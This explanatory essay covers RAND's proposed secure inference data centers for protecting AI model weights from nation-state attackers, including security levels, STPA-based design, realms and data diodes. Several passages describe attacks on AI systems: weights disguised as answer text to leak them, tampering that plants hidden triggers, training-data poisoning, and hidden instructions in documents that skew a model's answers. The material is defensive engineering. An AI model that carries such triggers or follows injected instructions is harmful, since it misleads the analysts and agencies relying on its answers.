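# RAND's secure inference data centers: protecting AI models from nation-state attackers

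## What RAND proposed and the threat it answers

A secure inference data center (SIDC) is a facility that only runs trained AI models, with enough protection that even the most capable governments should fail to steal the models or tamper with them. The name comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California with long ties to US national security work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers: A Vertically Integrated Strategy for Security Engineering*, published on August 4, 2026, describes a strategy for designing such facilities. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology did the research on its own initiative, using RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants.

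RAND's design is meant to protect the model, the algorithms behind it, and the data that users send and receive. It would divide a facility's systems into realms, each with its own permitted data and functions. Data diodes, hardware links that physically carry data in only one direction, would restrict the traffic, and fixed rules called cross-realm protocols would govern what may pass between realms. RAND wants those rules backed by formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

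"Vertically integrated" refers to RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, in which designers start from the facility's purpose and work down to the electronics, leaving out every feature the purpose does not require. An ordinary data center, by contrast, uses general-purpose servers and software because they are cheap and flexible, and its owner then adds security controls.

An SIDC has limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for most purposes, such as running a consumer chatbot, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

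RAND also says that SIDCs can be built today with proven technologies, although two years earlier it had judged this degree of protection out of reach. "Proven" applies to the components, such as diodes and formal proofs, and not to the assembled facility, which has no track record yet. In the same summary, RAND urges interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping.

RAND's summary covers the ingredients, the operating limits and the intended uses. It does not give the number of realms, the data rates across the links, the components that need proof, or the cost. Standard security engineering has answers to each of these, but they are not RAND's. In their March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made some of the same choices for an AI data center facing a state attacker, settling on fixed software, no networking and a minimal human presence.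 Steve Comer works at RAND, but the slides came before the August report and do not mention it, so they are evidence only of how people at RAND were thinking.

### Weights, inference and why a copy is worth stealing

A trained AI model's capabilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. During inference, which follows training, the hardware uses the finished weights to compute an answer to each request, normally without changing them.

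*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, is the reference work on protecting model weights. RAND (2024) published it two years before the SIDC proposal. It concentrates on weights because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development, including the computing power, the data and the accumulated research tricks. Reproducing them legitimately would require all of that, but a thief who has the weights needs only enough hardware to run inference and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

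Training a model costs far more than running it. The report cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of inference below $0.005 per thousand tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 12 trillion words. These are 2024 figures for 2024 models, but a thief avoids the training cost whatever the exact values are.

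Besides the financial loss, theft takes away the company's control over how its model is used. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot get the copy back. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had permanently leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

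The size of a model's weights helps a defender. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. Nobody can memorize that much data, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, which many engineers need to know. Most people who use a model also never need to read its weights directly. A defender can therefore hope to guard a few narrow exits and to notice, or physically prevent, a transfer of that size.

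Model weights are harder to protect when they are being used for inference. A company could keep an unused model in a vault with no network connection, and RAND's 2024 recommendations for the highest level of security come close to this. But they make an explicit exception for weights in production use, for which RAND said more research was needed. RAND also assumed that customers would want the model online nearly all the time, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. The SIDC proposal addresses weights in production use, partly by dropping that assumption. If users can accept limited connectivity, a company can isolate a model much more strongly while still using it to answer questions.

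### Theft and tampering

The two security failures that matter most here are loss of confidentiality, when someone obtains information they should not have, and loss of integrity, when someone changes information they should not be able to change.

Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the original still works as before and the owner may notice nothing. Tampering can be just as hard to notice. An intruder could alter a model so that it gives subtly wrong advice on one subject, or behaves differently when a request contains a certain phrase. Monitoring for large outbound transfers would not catch this, because no large amount of data leaves the data center. For a military planner or an emergency service that relies on the model's answers, tampering could well be worse than theft.

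The 2024 report dealt only with theft, copying and mimicry of model weights. It described integrity as important but left it out of scope, along with availability, which is whether the system works when people need it. For the SIDC design, RAND promises both confidentiality and integrity, and extends them to algorithms and inference data as well as weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit industry effort called the SL5 Task Force, also counts a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. An attacker can use inputs to poison a model or plant a hidden trigger in it, and can train an imitation on enough of its outputs. Algorithms pose a different problem because they are small enough for a person to memorize and take out. RAND's separate framework for them, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,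 Steratore and colleagues), found that protecting them against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

RAND's two objectives leave out availability, probably on purpose. The draft standard lists it as a third. An SIDC seems to give up some availability by limiting its connections and freezing its software, which fits the 2024 advice that, at the highest level, security should come well ahead of keeping the service running.

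### Five levels and five kinds of attacker

RAND describes an SIDC as a "Security Level 5" facility. The security-level scale also comes from the 2024 report, and the SL5 Task Force took its name from that scale.

Nevo and colleagues defined each security level as the protection needed against one category of attacker. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, each including all the abilities of the ones below it. They then listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and rated, with experts' help, how feasible each was for each category on a scale of 1 to 5. They assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker had a real chance of using the attack it defends against,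 and adjusted the results after further rounds of expert comment.

| Level | What it should withstand | Who that includes | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing off untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept on servers only; mandatory outside security reviews |
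| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
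| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

Security levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) can both involve attacks by the same country. RAND estimates that a leading intelligence service can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, and a target that meets SL4 should withstand most of them. SL5 is for a target that the same service has made its top priority.

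Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as having the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use state infrastructure and the access their government has built up over decades. RAND's definition of OC5 includes human intelligence and physical operations as well as hacking, along with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure.

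Even the billion-dollar figure may understate the threat. RAND warns against judging a system's security by what an attack on it would cost from scratch, because states reuse their tools. Once an agency has paid to find an unknown flaw in common software, using it against one more target costs little. To show the scale of such activity, the report cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and had plans to place millions of physical and digital implants.

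The report identifies eight attack methods that are probably infeasible for the first three categories of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have prepared for them. A defender has to cover every route of attack, because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Secure software, for example, does not stop an attacker who bribes a technician. This is a large part of the case for a purpose-built facility, where designers can remove a route of attack altogether instead of guarding it.

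The top levels of RAND's scale are less reliable than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, with views ranging from the belief that the SL3 measures would already stop everybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The evidence that might settle the matter is mostly secret, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The definitions reflect this uncertainty, saying that systems at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

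So "SL5 facility" describes a design goal, supported by expert judgment about which measures ought to be enough. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They also grade only resistance to theft, so the SL5 label does not cover the integrity that the SIDC proposal promises, which needs separate justification.

### Where the leading companies stand

On December 4, 2026, four months after the SIDC proposal, the *Financial Times* reported on security at two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed the main finding, that neither company has sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and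 Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, gave a harsher assessment under her own name. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her as saying the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

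The exact number warrants some caution. Anthropic disputed how the report characterized the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. An outside assessor can miss both good and bad defenses. Faisal adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story. If Anthropic's description is right, RAND also wrote the scale, graded the companies on it and proposed a facility that would score at the top. The grades could still be right, but a second assessor would help.

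The broader finding, that these companies could not keep out a determined state, is much better supported, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its present defenses are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other frontier developer was secure enough against them either. The admission about insiders is relevant to level 3 as well as the levels above it, because RAND put insiders in the third category, though an employee trained and placed by a foreign intelligence service would be harder to stop than a disgruntled one.

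*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from earlier in 2026, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3. It described a reported breach that April in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access, an attack far less sophisticated than an OC5 operation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the labs were hiring from the intelligence agencies to bring in people who know the adversary.

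The gap persists partly because closing it would slow the companies down. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean isolating systems from external networks, tightening supply chains and restricting what employees can access. Mehta notes that such measures could hold back the development of new models. A lab has hundreds of people who want to experiment on the latest model every day, and each restriction slows their work.

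An SIDC avoids much of that conflict because nobody does research in it. The facility runs a finished model to answer requests, and the software around the model stays fixed. But because it only runs finished models, it can't protect weights kept where the models were developed. RAND's 2024 report warned that a well-protected system is no use if a less secure copy of the weights exists, and a model that a company trained at level 3 will usually still be on that company's own servers. A foreign service that wanted the weights would target those servers. The SL5 Task Force's draft addresses this harder problem by also covering training and internal use at the labs.

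For a model that also exists elsewhere, then, the SIDC may contribute most by keeping an agency's questions and the model's answers secret and by preventing anyone from altering the installed copy. It can do both regardless of what happens to the copy at the lab, but preventing alterations only helps if the weights were sound when they arrived.

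## Deciding what must not happen and which limits to accept

In their March 2026 talk, Comer and Young described starting with the facility's goals and the losses its owner could not accept. Engineers protecting a model could instead start with a catalog of known attacks, such as the 38 in RAND's 2024 report, and add a defense against each. Comer and Young classed this threat-first approach as tactics, which suits assessing design choices already made, and starting from losses as strategy, because it can guide those choices.

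The RAND researchers first wrote down the steps of the data center's process and a generic architecture for it. Next they cut the steps and features that the process could do without. They then defined how each controller (any person, program or device that directs something else) should behave and which constraints it had to obey. After that they refined the result and repeated the cycle. Cutting features early saves work because nobody has to write or enforce rules for them. Remote login, for example, requires rules about who may log in, from where and after what checks.

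The talk may well describe an early stage of the project that became RAND's August report, but RAND's summary of that report does not confirm it. The summary does not mention STPA, Young or the talk, and Comer and Young did not separate inference from training. The evidence for a connection is the similar design choices and Comer's work. He has researched "tailored systems security engineering" and spent 12 years supporting US government cyber operations, according to his RAND staff profile, *Steven F. Comer*. RAND's reasons for its operating limits could still differ from those in the talk.

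### From losses to constraints

The talk applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a way to address accidents in which every part worked. In Washington state, for example, drivers once could not get rental cars off the ferries. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, and the ferries moved the parked cars. Older methods estimate how likely each component is to fail and then combine the results, which is little help when nothing has failed. They also treat failures as random. Leveson and Thomas point out that software and people do not fail at random, and attackers also choose their targets deliberately.

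STPA has four steps. The analysts first agree on which losses the people concerned could not accept, such as the loss of sensitive information. For each loss they identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that the designers can control and that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. At a nuclear plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can control it, while the wind is an outside condition. In security the worst case is a realistic assumption because an attacker will try to bring it about. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, which is a condition the system has to maintain.

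The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. Each controller issues control actions, receives feedback, and chooses its actions using a process model, its stored picture of the situation. The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A control action can create a hazard if the controller issues it, fails to issue it, issues it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too early or too late. In the fourth step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could occur and use these scenarios to set further constraints on individual components.

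*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose computer disabled its thruster in midair. The landing legs had vibrated as they deployed and triggered a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model showed the craft on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe the same fault in the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines shut down 40 meters above the surface. The software met its requirements, which didn't mention the false signals.

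This invented example applies the steps to theft and uses no details from RAND's design. In it, every answer leaves the facility through an output gate, a small device that releases or blocks each message.

- Loss: the weights leave the facility and reach someone who has no permission to hold them.
- Hazard: data from the weights is on a path that leads out of the facility.
- System-level constraint: data from the weights must stay off every path that leads out.
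- Control structure: an inference server sends each finished answer to the output gate. The gate's feedback is the format and length of the message and the total it has released that day.
- Unsafe control action: the gate releases a message that contains part of the weights.
- Scenario: an intruder has altered the inference server so that it cuts the weights into small pieces and disguises each one as the text of an ordinary answer. Format and length are both acceptable, so the gate releases the message.
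- Constraint on the gate: it must release no more than 10 megabytes a day in total, whatever the messages contain.

At 10 megabytes a day, sending out one terabyte of weights would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. An intruder who compressed the weights to an eighth of their size would still need 34 years. The gate can enforce this limit without recognizing disguised data, which matters because an attacker can always invent another disguise. But the limit does little to protect smaller secrets, such as an algorithm or an agency's questions, which would fit easily into one day's allowance. The analysts would have to derive separate constraints for those.

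Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and most industrial uses at the time concerned safety rather than security. They also acknowledge that a control structure does not normally capture purely physical relationships, such as two components being close together. This limitation could matter a great deal here because side channels, which are unintended leaks through effects such as radio emissions or power use, depend on such relationships. Analysts who relied on the control structure diagram alone could miss them.

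Testing that starts from attacks has gaps too. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes weaknesses of red teams, which imitate attackers. When they test generative AI, they tend to attack the model and neglect the system around it, and they often fail to connect their findings to real-world harm.

Comer and Young found that the results of their method depended on who took part. They needed subject-matter experts to refine the design accurately and a facilitator where they departed from standard STPA. They also told executives that agreeing on strategy first saves money and time ("2 days vs 2 months") but didn't explain what they had compared.

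### From a constraint to a circuit

Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a system-level constraint, because doing so can rule out a better one. But someone eventually has to choose a solution, and that choice determines how much else the owner has to trust. If engineers write the output gate as a program on an ordinary server, the 10-megabyte limit holds only as long as nobody compromises the operating system, the network driver or the firmware, or steals the administrator's password.

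RAND's concept-to-circuit method continues from this stage down to the hardware. For the gate, it might lead engineers to replace the program with a link whose circuit cannot carry more than about 930 bits per second, or 10 megabytes a day. An intruder who took over every computer in the facility could not make the link any faster, and the circuit is simple enough that engineers have a realistic chance of proving it does what it should.

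The limit would also slow service for users. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes and would take 26 seconds to send, so the whole facility could send around 3,300 such answers a day.

Comer and Young used Leveson's intent specification format to keep design decisions connected to the reasons for them. It describes a system at several levels, from its purpose through its design principles and required behavior to its physical parts, and each level gives the reasons for the one below. They needed only the top three levels to make choices that would hold for any architecture. They came to treat the data center as a "factory," presumably one that takes in requests and turns out answers.

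### Five limits and their costs

Comer and Young made five trade-offs, each of which gives up something that data center customers normally expect. The first was to give up constant availability, so service would be intermittent and users would have to tolerate delay. An intruder who plants malicious code usually needs to send it instructions, watch the results and adjust, and long gaps in service slow this down. The gaps also give operators time to screen traffic. But long delays rule out anything like a conversation, and they are worse for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. If an agent needed 200 exchanges with outside tools and each took ten minutes, the task would last more than 33 hours. Putting the tools inside the facility would avoid most of the waiting, but it would bring back software that the designers wanted to remove.

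They also chose fixed software and no networking. "No networking" presumably rules out only the general-purpose kind that lets computers open connections to one another, since users still need some way to reach the model. Without it, an intruder cannot log in from outside or move between machines in the usual ways. Fixing the software prevents attackers from getting malicious code in through updates. Russian intelligence did this in 2020, when it hid code in genuine updates to SolarWinds' network-management software and thousands of organizations installed them. With no networking, the model cannot search the web or consult a live database, so users have to include any current information it needs in each request. If the weights are fixed too, users keep an aging model while better ones appear elsewhere.

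A state that has stockpiled flaws in common operating systems cannot use them against custom, special-purpose equipment that runs none of those systems, and it will struggle to obtain a copy of the equipment to practice on. Comer and Young judged that the usual alternative, general-purpose equipment with added controls, has "limited upside." But the owner of custom equipment must pay design costs that many customers would otherwise share, and mistakes may go unnoticed longer because fewer outsiders test the equipment. The AI chips would probably still be commercial products running commercial software, since hardly any organization could design a competitive chip for a single facility.

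Restricting physical inputs makes it harder to bring in a doctored spare part or an infected memory stick, but the facility then has to stock its spares in advance or accept falling capacity. If 5% of its working AI chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 86% would still work after three years, which some owners might tolerate. To reduce the risk from suppliers, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the US Department of Commerce map AI data center supply chains and discourage companies from buying the components in China.

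A minimal staff gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to bribe or threaten, but it also leaves fewer people to make repairs. Data centers with small crews usually depend on remote management, which the ban on networking rules out, so a fault might have to wait for a scheduled visit. Accepting interruptions probably makes several of the other limits workable, because users who accept them can tolerate slow repairs and a shortage of spare parts.

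### Which users could accept the limits

RAND's summary doesn't explain why it recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilots. National security fits best. Intelligence analysts already do much of their work on isolated networks and cannot paste secret documents into a public chatbot. A model could translate a batch of intercepted messages or compare a thousand reports overnight, using only material included in the request. Even a slow frontier model is a clear gain for an agency that would otherwise have none for its secret work. But national security also includes work that depends on fresh data and answers within seconds, such as defending a network during an intrusion.

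Emergency response is harder to reconcile with a service that has delays. A dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest cannot wait for the next window. Demand also surges without warning, and a facility with almost no staff may not be able to fix a fault before the emergency is over. But officials who plan evacuation routes before hurricane season or allocate vaccines during an epidemic have hours or days, and they have good reason to want answers that nobody has altered. An isolated facility might also keep serving responders during a cyberattack that took public AI services offline, provided they could still reach it.

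The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the March talk described the service as delay-tolerant, but RAND's August summary does not list delay among the operating constraints. A narrow link can still deliver a short answer quickly, as the 26-second example shows. If RAND's design responds promptly, it could help a command center manage a flood, but if the service is also intermittent, the recommendation makes sense only for planning and slow-moving emergencies.

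Operators can accept almost any inconvenience in a pilot project, since part of its purpose is to find out which inconveniences matter. They could run the first pilot with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so that a flaw in the unfinished design would not expose a secret model.

### Fixed software and the case for patching

Fixed software goes against the common security advice to install updates promptly. People keep finding flaws in old code, and a facility that never changes its software keeps every flaw it opened with. A state attacker with years to spend could find one and count on it still being there.

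On June 9, 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The argument concerns models, not the infrastructure that runs them, although it seemed to strengthen this objection. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) deals with guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system may answer, and with attacks that arrive through the prompt.

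Vassilev's proof adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits." There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them. A simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that case, then output the prompt. The program would need only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for its instructions, so for large *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits. It would therefore output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So there must be true statements that the checker cannot verify.

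Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. The checker in the proof misses truths about the length of the shortest program that generates a given prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that accepted only ten approved questions would block everything else. The practical evidence for the conclusion is better. There are endless ways to disguise a request, and Vassilev cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

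The paper counts infrastructure protections as one kind of guardrail, but it does not analyze software patching. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev contrasts AI with traditional software, where finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws has been hard and has often required the resources of a nation-state. This difficulty offers little reassurance to the owner of an SIDC, because the expected attacker is a nation-state. NIST addresses infrastructure separately in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft that examines threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security.

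NIST's argument still applies to the guardrails around a model in an SIDC if they are part of the fixed software. Anyone who found a prompt that got past them could keep using it. The users would presumably be vetted, so the likelier danger is that an analyst unknowingly submits an outside document containing hidden instructions that skew the model's answer. NIST reports that Vassilev recommends constant testing, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Fixed software would prevent the updates, but an SIDC's operator could still do the testing, and could limit the damage because a device like the output gate works however the model behaves.

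For the infrastructure, the usual reply is that a system with fewer features needs fewer patches. Many updates to an ordinary server fix functions that an SIDC would not contain, such as remote login or web browsing. The remaining flaws are harder to exploit if an attacker cannot reach them over a network, and each skipped update gives attackers one less chance to slip in malicious code. This argument is convincing for something as small as the output gate, but much less so for the software that runs commercial AI chips, which is large, changes often, and is hard for a customer to cut down to a few functions.

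"Fixed" could also mean unchanged between scheduled rebuilds. The operator would shut the facility down, install a complete new version that engineers had checked elsewhere, and restart. RAND does not say in its summary whether its design allows this. Each rebuild would briefly reopen a route for malicious code, so the operator would have to weigh that danger against the flaws the new version fixes. The decision is easier if users tolerate interruptions. The operator could then respond to a serious flaw by turning the facility off until a corrected version was ready, which a company with millions of customers could hardly do.

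## Dividing the facility into separate realms

An output gate that releases 10 megabytes a day protects the weights only if they have no other way out. If the inference server also connects to a backup system, an intruder can bypass the gate and copy the weights to the backup. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of the facility connect to each other before they decide what each boundary device should check.

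Partitioning also limits what an intruder gains from a break-in. The part that receives outside requests is the easiest to attack, and in an undivided facility, an intruder who takes it over can start working toward the weights. Dividing the facility keeps the weights out of that part and leaves it only a narrow connection to the rest of the facility. Because each part does a single job, engineers also have a better chance of checking it thoroughly.

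### Where the idea comes from

The principle comes from military computing, where designers wanted one computer to hold secrets at several levels of classification. Their usual plan was a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that enforced the secrecy rules on all the other software. If engineers could prove the kernel correct, they would not have to check anything else.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used printing to show why this plan kept failing. A program that manages everyone's print jobs has to read files at every classification level, so it runs at the highest one. The kernel's rules stop a program at that level from changing less classified files, because it could hide secrets in them. The print program therefore cannot delete those files after printing them. Designers exempted it from the rules so that it could. Real systems needed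 many such exemptions, and their security then depended on every exempt program being correct.

Rushby's alternative was to give each function its own machine and connect the machines only where the design required it. One example was a device that encrypted a computer's messages before they entered a network. One box handled the unencrypted messages, another handled the network, and an encryption unit sat between them. The boxes also needed a direct line for addressing information, which a compromised first box could use to leak secrets. The software in that box was too large to verify, so Rushby put a small "censor" on the direct line to check that the traffic looked like addressing information. The censor was the only software that had to work for the messages to stay secret. It reduced leaks to an acceptable rate, much as the output gate does, but did not stop them completely.

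Two years later, Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System*, applied the idea to a network of standard Unix computers. They restricted each computer to one classification level and put a small trustworthy unit between it and the network. Nobody had to modify or trust the computers. They ran at full speed, whereas general-purpose systems built on security kernels ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones. Rushby and Randell distinguished separation, which keeps things apart, from mediation, which controls what passes between them. They separated activities by using different machines, one machine at different times with a reset in between, encryption, and a separation kernel, which is a small program that makes one processor behave like several isolated machines.

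In 1981, Rushby expected a single processor with a separation kernel to be cheaper than separate machines for most systems. But in an SIDC, a few small boundary computers add almost nothing to the price of a building full of AI chips. Machines that share no processor or memory also leave an intruder fewer routes between them.

Physical separation is still common in classified work. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues describe a "swivel-chair setup" in which an operator turns between computers, each connected to a different classified system. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems, which have no network connection to the outside.

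### Six illustrative realms

The six realms below are an illustration based on standard security engineering, not RAND's own division.

| Realm | Its job | What it may hold | What it must never hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request intake | Receives requests and checks who sent them | The request it is currently handling | Weights, answers |
| Weight storage and loading | Keeps the master copy and loads it into the computation realm | Weights and the records used to check them | Requests, answers |
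| Computation | Runs the model | Weights, current requests, unfinished answers | Requests from earlier sessions |
| Output release | Checks, limits and sends answers | Finished answers | Weights, the text of requests |
| Maintenance | Diagnoses faults; prepares spare parts and software | Fault codes, approved software | Weights, requests, answers |
| Logging | Records what happened and when | Event codes, times, message sizes | Weights, the text of requests or answers |

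The computation realm is the hardest to secure because it holds the weights and the users' requests in readable form while the model runs, and it contains the largest and most complicated software. Designers should assume that a state attacker may take control of it and put most of their effort into securing its outgoing connections, as Rushby did with the box that was too large to verify.

They should still try to keep intruders out. In the SL5 Task Force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code to run close to the weights, in what they call a Weight Enclave, and ban interactive programming tools there. But they point out that an attacker may be able to combine approved operations to leak the weights. For example, one approved operation might copy weights into memory, and another might send the contents of memory out as an answer.

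### The journey of a request

Suppose an analyst asks the model to compare two intercepted messages. The analyst's terminal turns the request into plain text, numbers it and signs it with the analyst's digital key. Only a user can start this transfer. The intake realm checks the request's signature and length and confirms that the text contains only permitted characters. It rejects attachments, because opening a PDF or a spreadsheet takes complicated software that is likely to contain flaws.

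Intake then sends the computation realm a fixed-length record containing the text, the request number and the user's number. Only intake can start this transfer, and the computation realm cannot send anything back. A small separate device on the line checks the length and characters again, because an intruder who controlled intake could turn off its checks.

These checks do little to stop instructions to the model hidden in one of the intercepted messages. Thiergart and colleagues would hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passed automated screening, and people would review any data the screening flagged. But they say no current screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

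When the model finishes, the computation realm starts a transfer to output release, sending the answer, the request number, and a fingerprint of the request it received. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from data so that practically any change to the data gives a different number. The output gate has to check the format, length and daily total before encryption, because encrypted data looks random and could contain anything.

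Output release then encrypts the answer and sends it to the analyst. It takes addresses from its own fixed list, so an intruder in the computation realm cannot add a recipient but could still send an answer to the wrong recipient on the list. The analyst's terminal compares the returned fingerprint with the original request, and a mismatch would show that someone had changed the request on the way in. If the request failed a check at intake, the analyst would get no answer, unless the designers added another line for error messages.

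Hardware can enforce the direction of each transfer, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence agency, warns that a data diode without further checks does not securely connect networks of different sensitivity. A diode that only lets data in stops secrets from leaving through that line, but malicious code can still enter through it.

Finally, the computation realm has to discard the request. NIST notes that if an AI chip's memory is not properly cleared after a task, the next user may be able to read what remains. An intruder could disable a program that clears the memory, so it is safer to cut the power and reload everything from the master copy before another agency uses the facility. At 10 gigabytes a second, reloading a terabyte of weights would take less than two minutes. This method would not remove malicious code from firmware, the software built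 into individual components. Such code can survive a restart and even a reinstallation of the operating system.

### The journey of a new model

A request is usually a few thousand bytes, and users may send thousands a day. A new model is terabytes in size and might arrive twice a year, so the owner can handle it with slow manual steps.

Before delivery, the developer computes and signs a fingerprint of the weights. A courier brings the encrypted weights on drives, while the signed fingerprint and the decryption key travel separately. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorize any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group. One way to enforce this is to give each person only part of the key.

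At the facility, the two custodians start the transfer by connecting the drives to a receiving machine at the edge of the weight storage realm. Each drive contains a small computer with its own firmware, which an attacker could have altered on the way. The drives therefore never connect to any other machine, and the custodians destroy them afterward.

The receiving machine checks that the file has the expected size and layout and contains only numbers, then passes on only the contents. Some common model file formats can also carry programs that run when someone opens the file. NIST reports a significant increase in incidents involving malicious models on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. The weight storage realm then computes the fingerprint itself and compares it with the one the developer signed.

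The custodians also start the next transfer, which moves a copy of the weights from the storage realm to the computation realm. The storage realm checks the fingerprint again as it sends them. No data can travel back along this line, so an intruder in the computation realm cannot change the master copy.

Before users can reach the new model, engineers give it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those the developer recorded on the same kind of hardware. A difference might come from altered weights, a wrong setting or a faulty chip. NIST warns that factory tests miss many defective chips, which can then miscalculate without anyone noticing. It also recommends that a person give final approval before a model goes into use. Once the owner has approved the model, the operator opens the intake realm to requests.

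### Weights altered before delivery

The fingerprint shows only that the facility received the file the developer signed. If an attacker switches the drives in transit, the check fails and the custodians know at once. But if the attacker changed the weights at the developer's offices before anyone signed them, the altered model has a valid signature and passes every check.

The developer can make this harder by having several people record the fingerprint on separately managed machines as soon as training ends, and again after each later adjustment. An unexplained change between two records would reveal tampering. These records do not help if the attacker poisoned the training data, because no clean version ever existed to compare against.

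The trial questions would probably also miss a well-made hidden trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and the model may behave normally on all but one. The first sign might be a strange answer on one subject, which an analyst could easily mistake for an ordinary error. For important decisions, users could ask a second model from a different developer the same question, though two models will often disagree even when neither has been tampered with.

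### What still has to work

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Daughety and colleagues distinguish a trusted system, which people believe can withstand an attack, from a trustworthy system, which someone has proved can withstand it. Partitioning can leave so few trusted components that engineers have a realistic chance of proving them correct, but it does not by itself make any component trustworthy.

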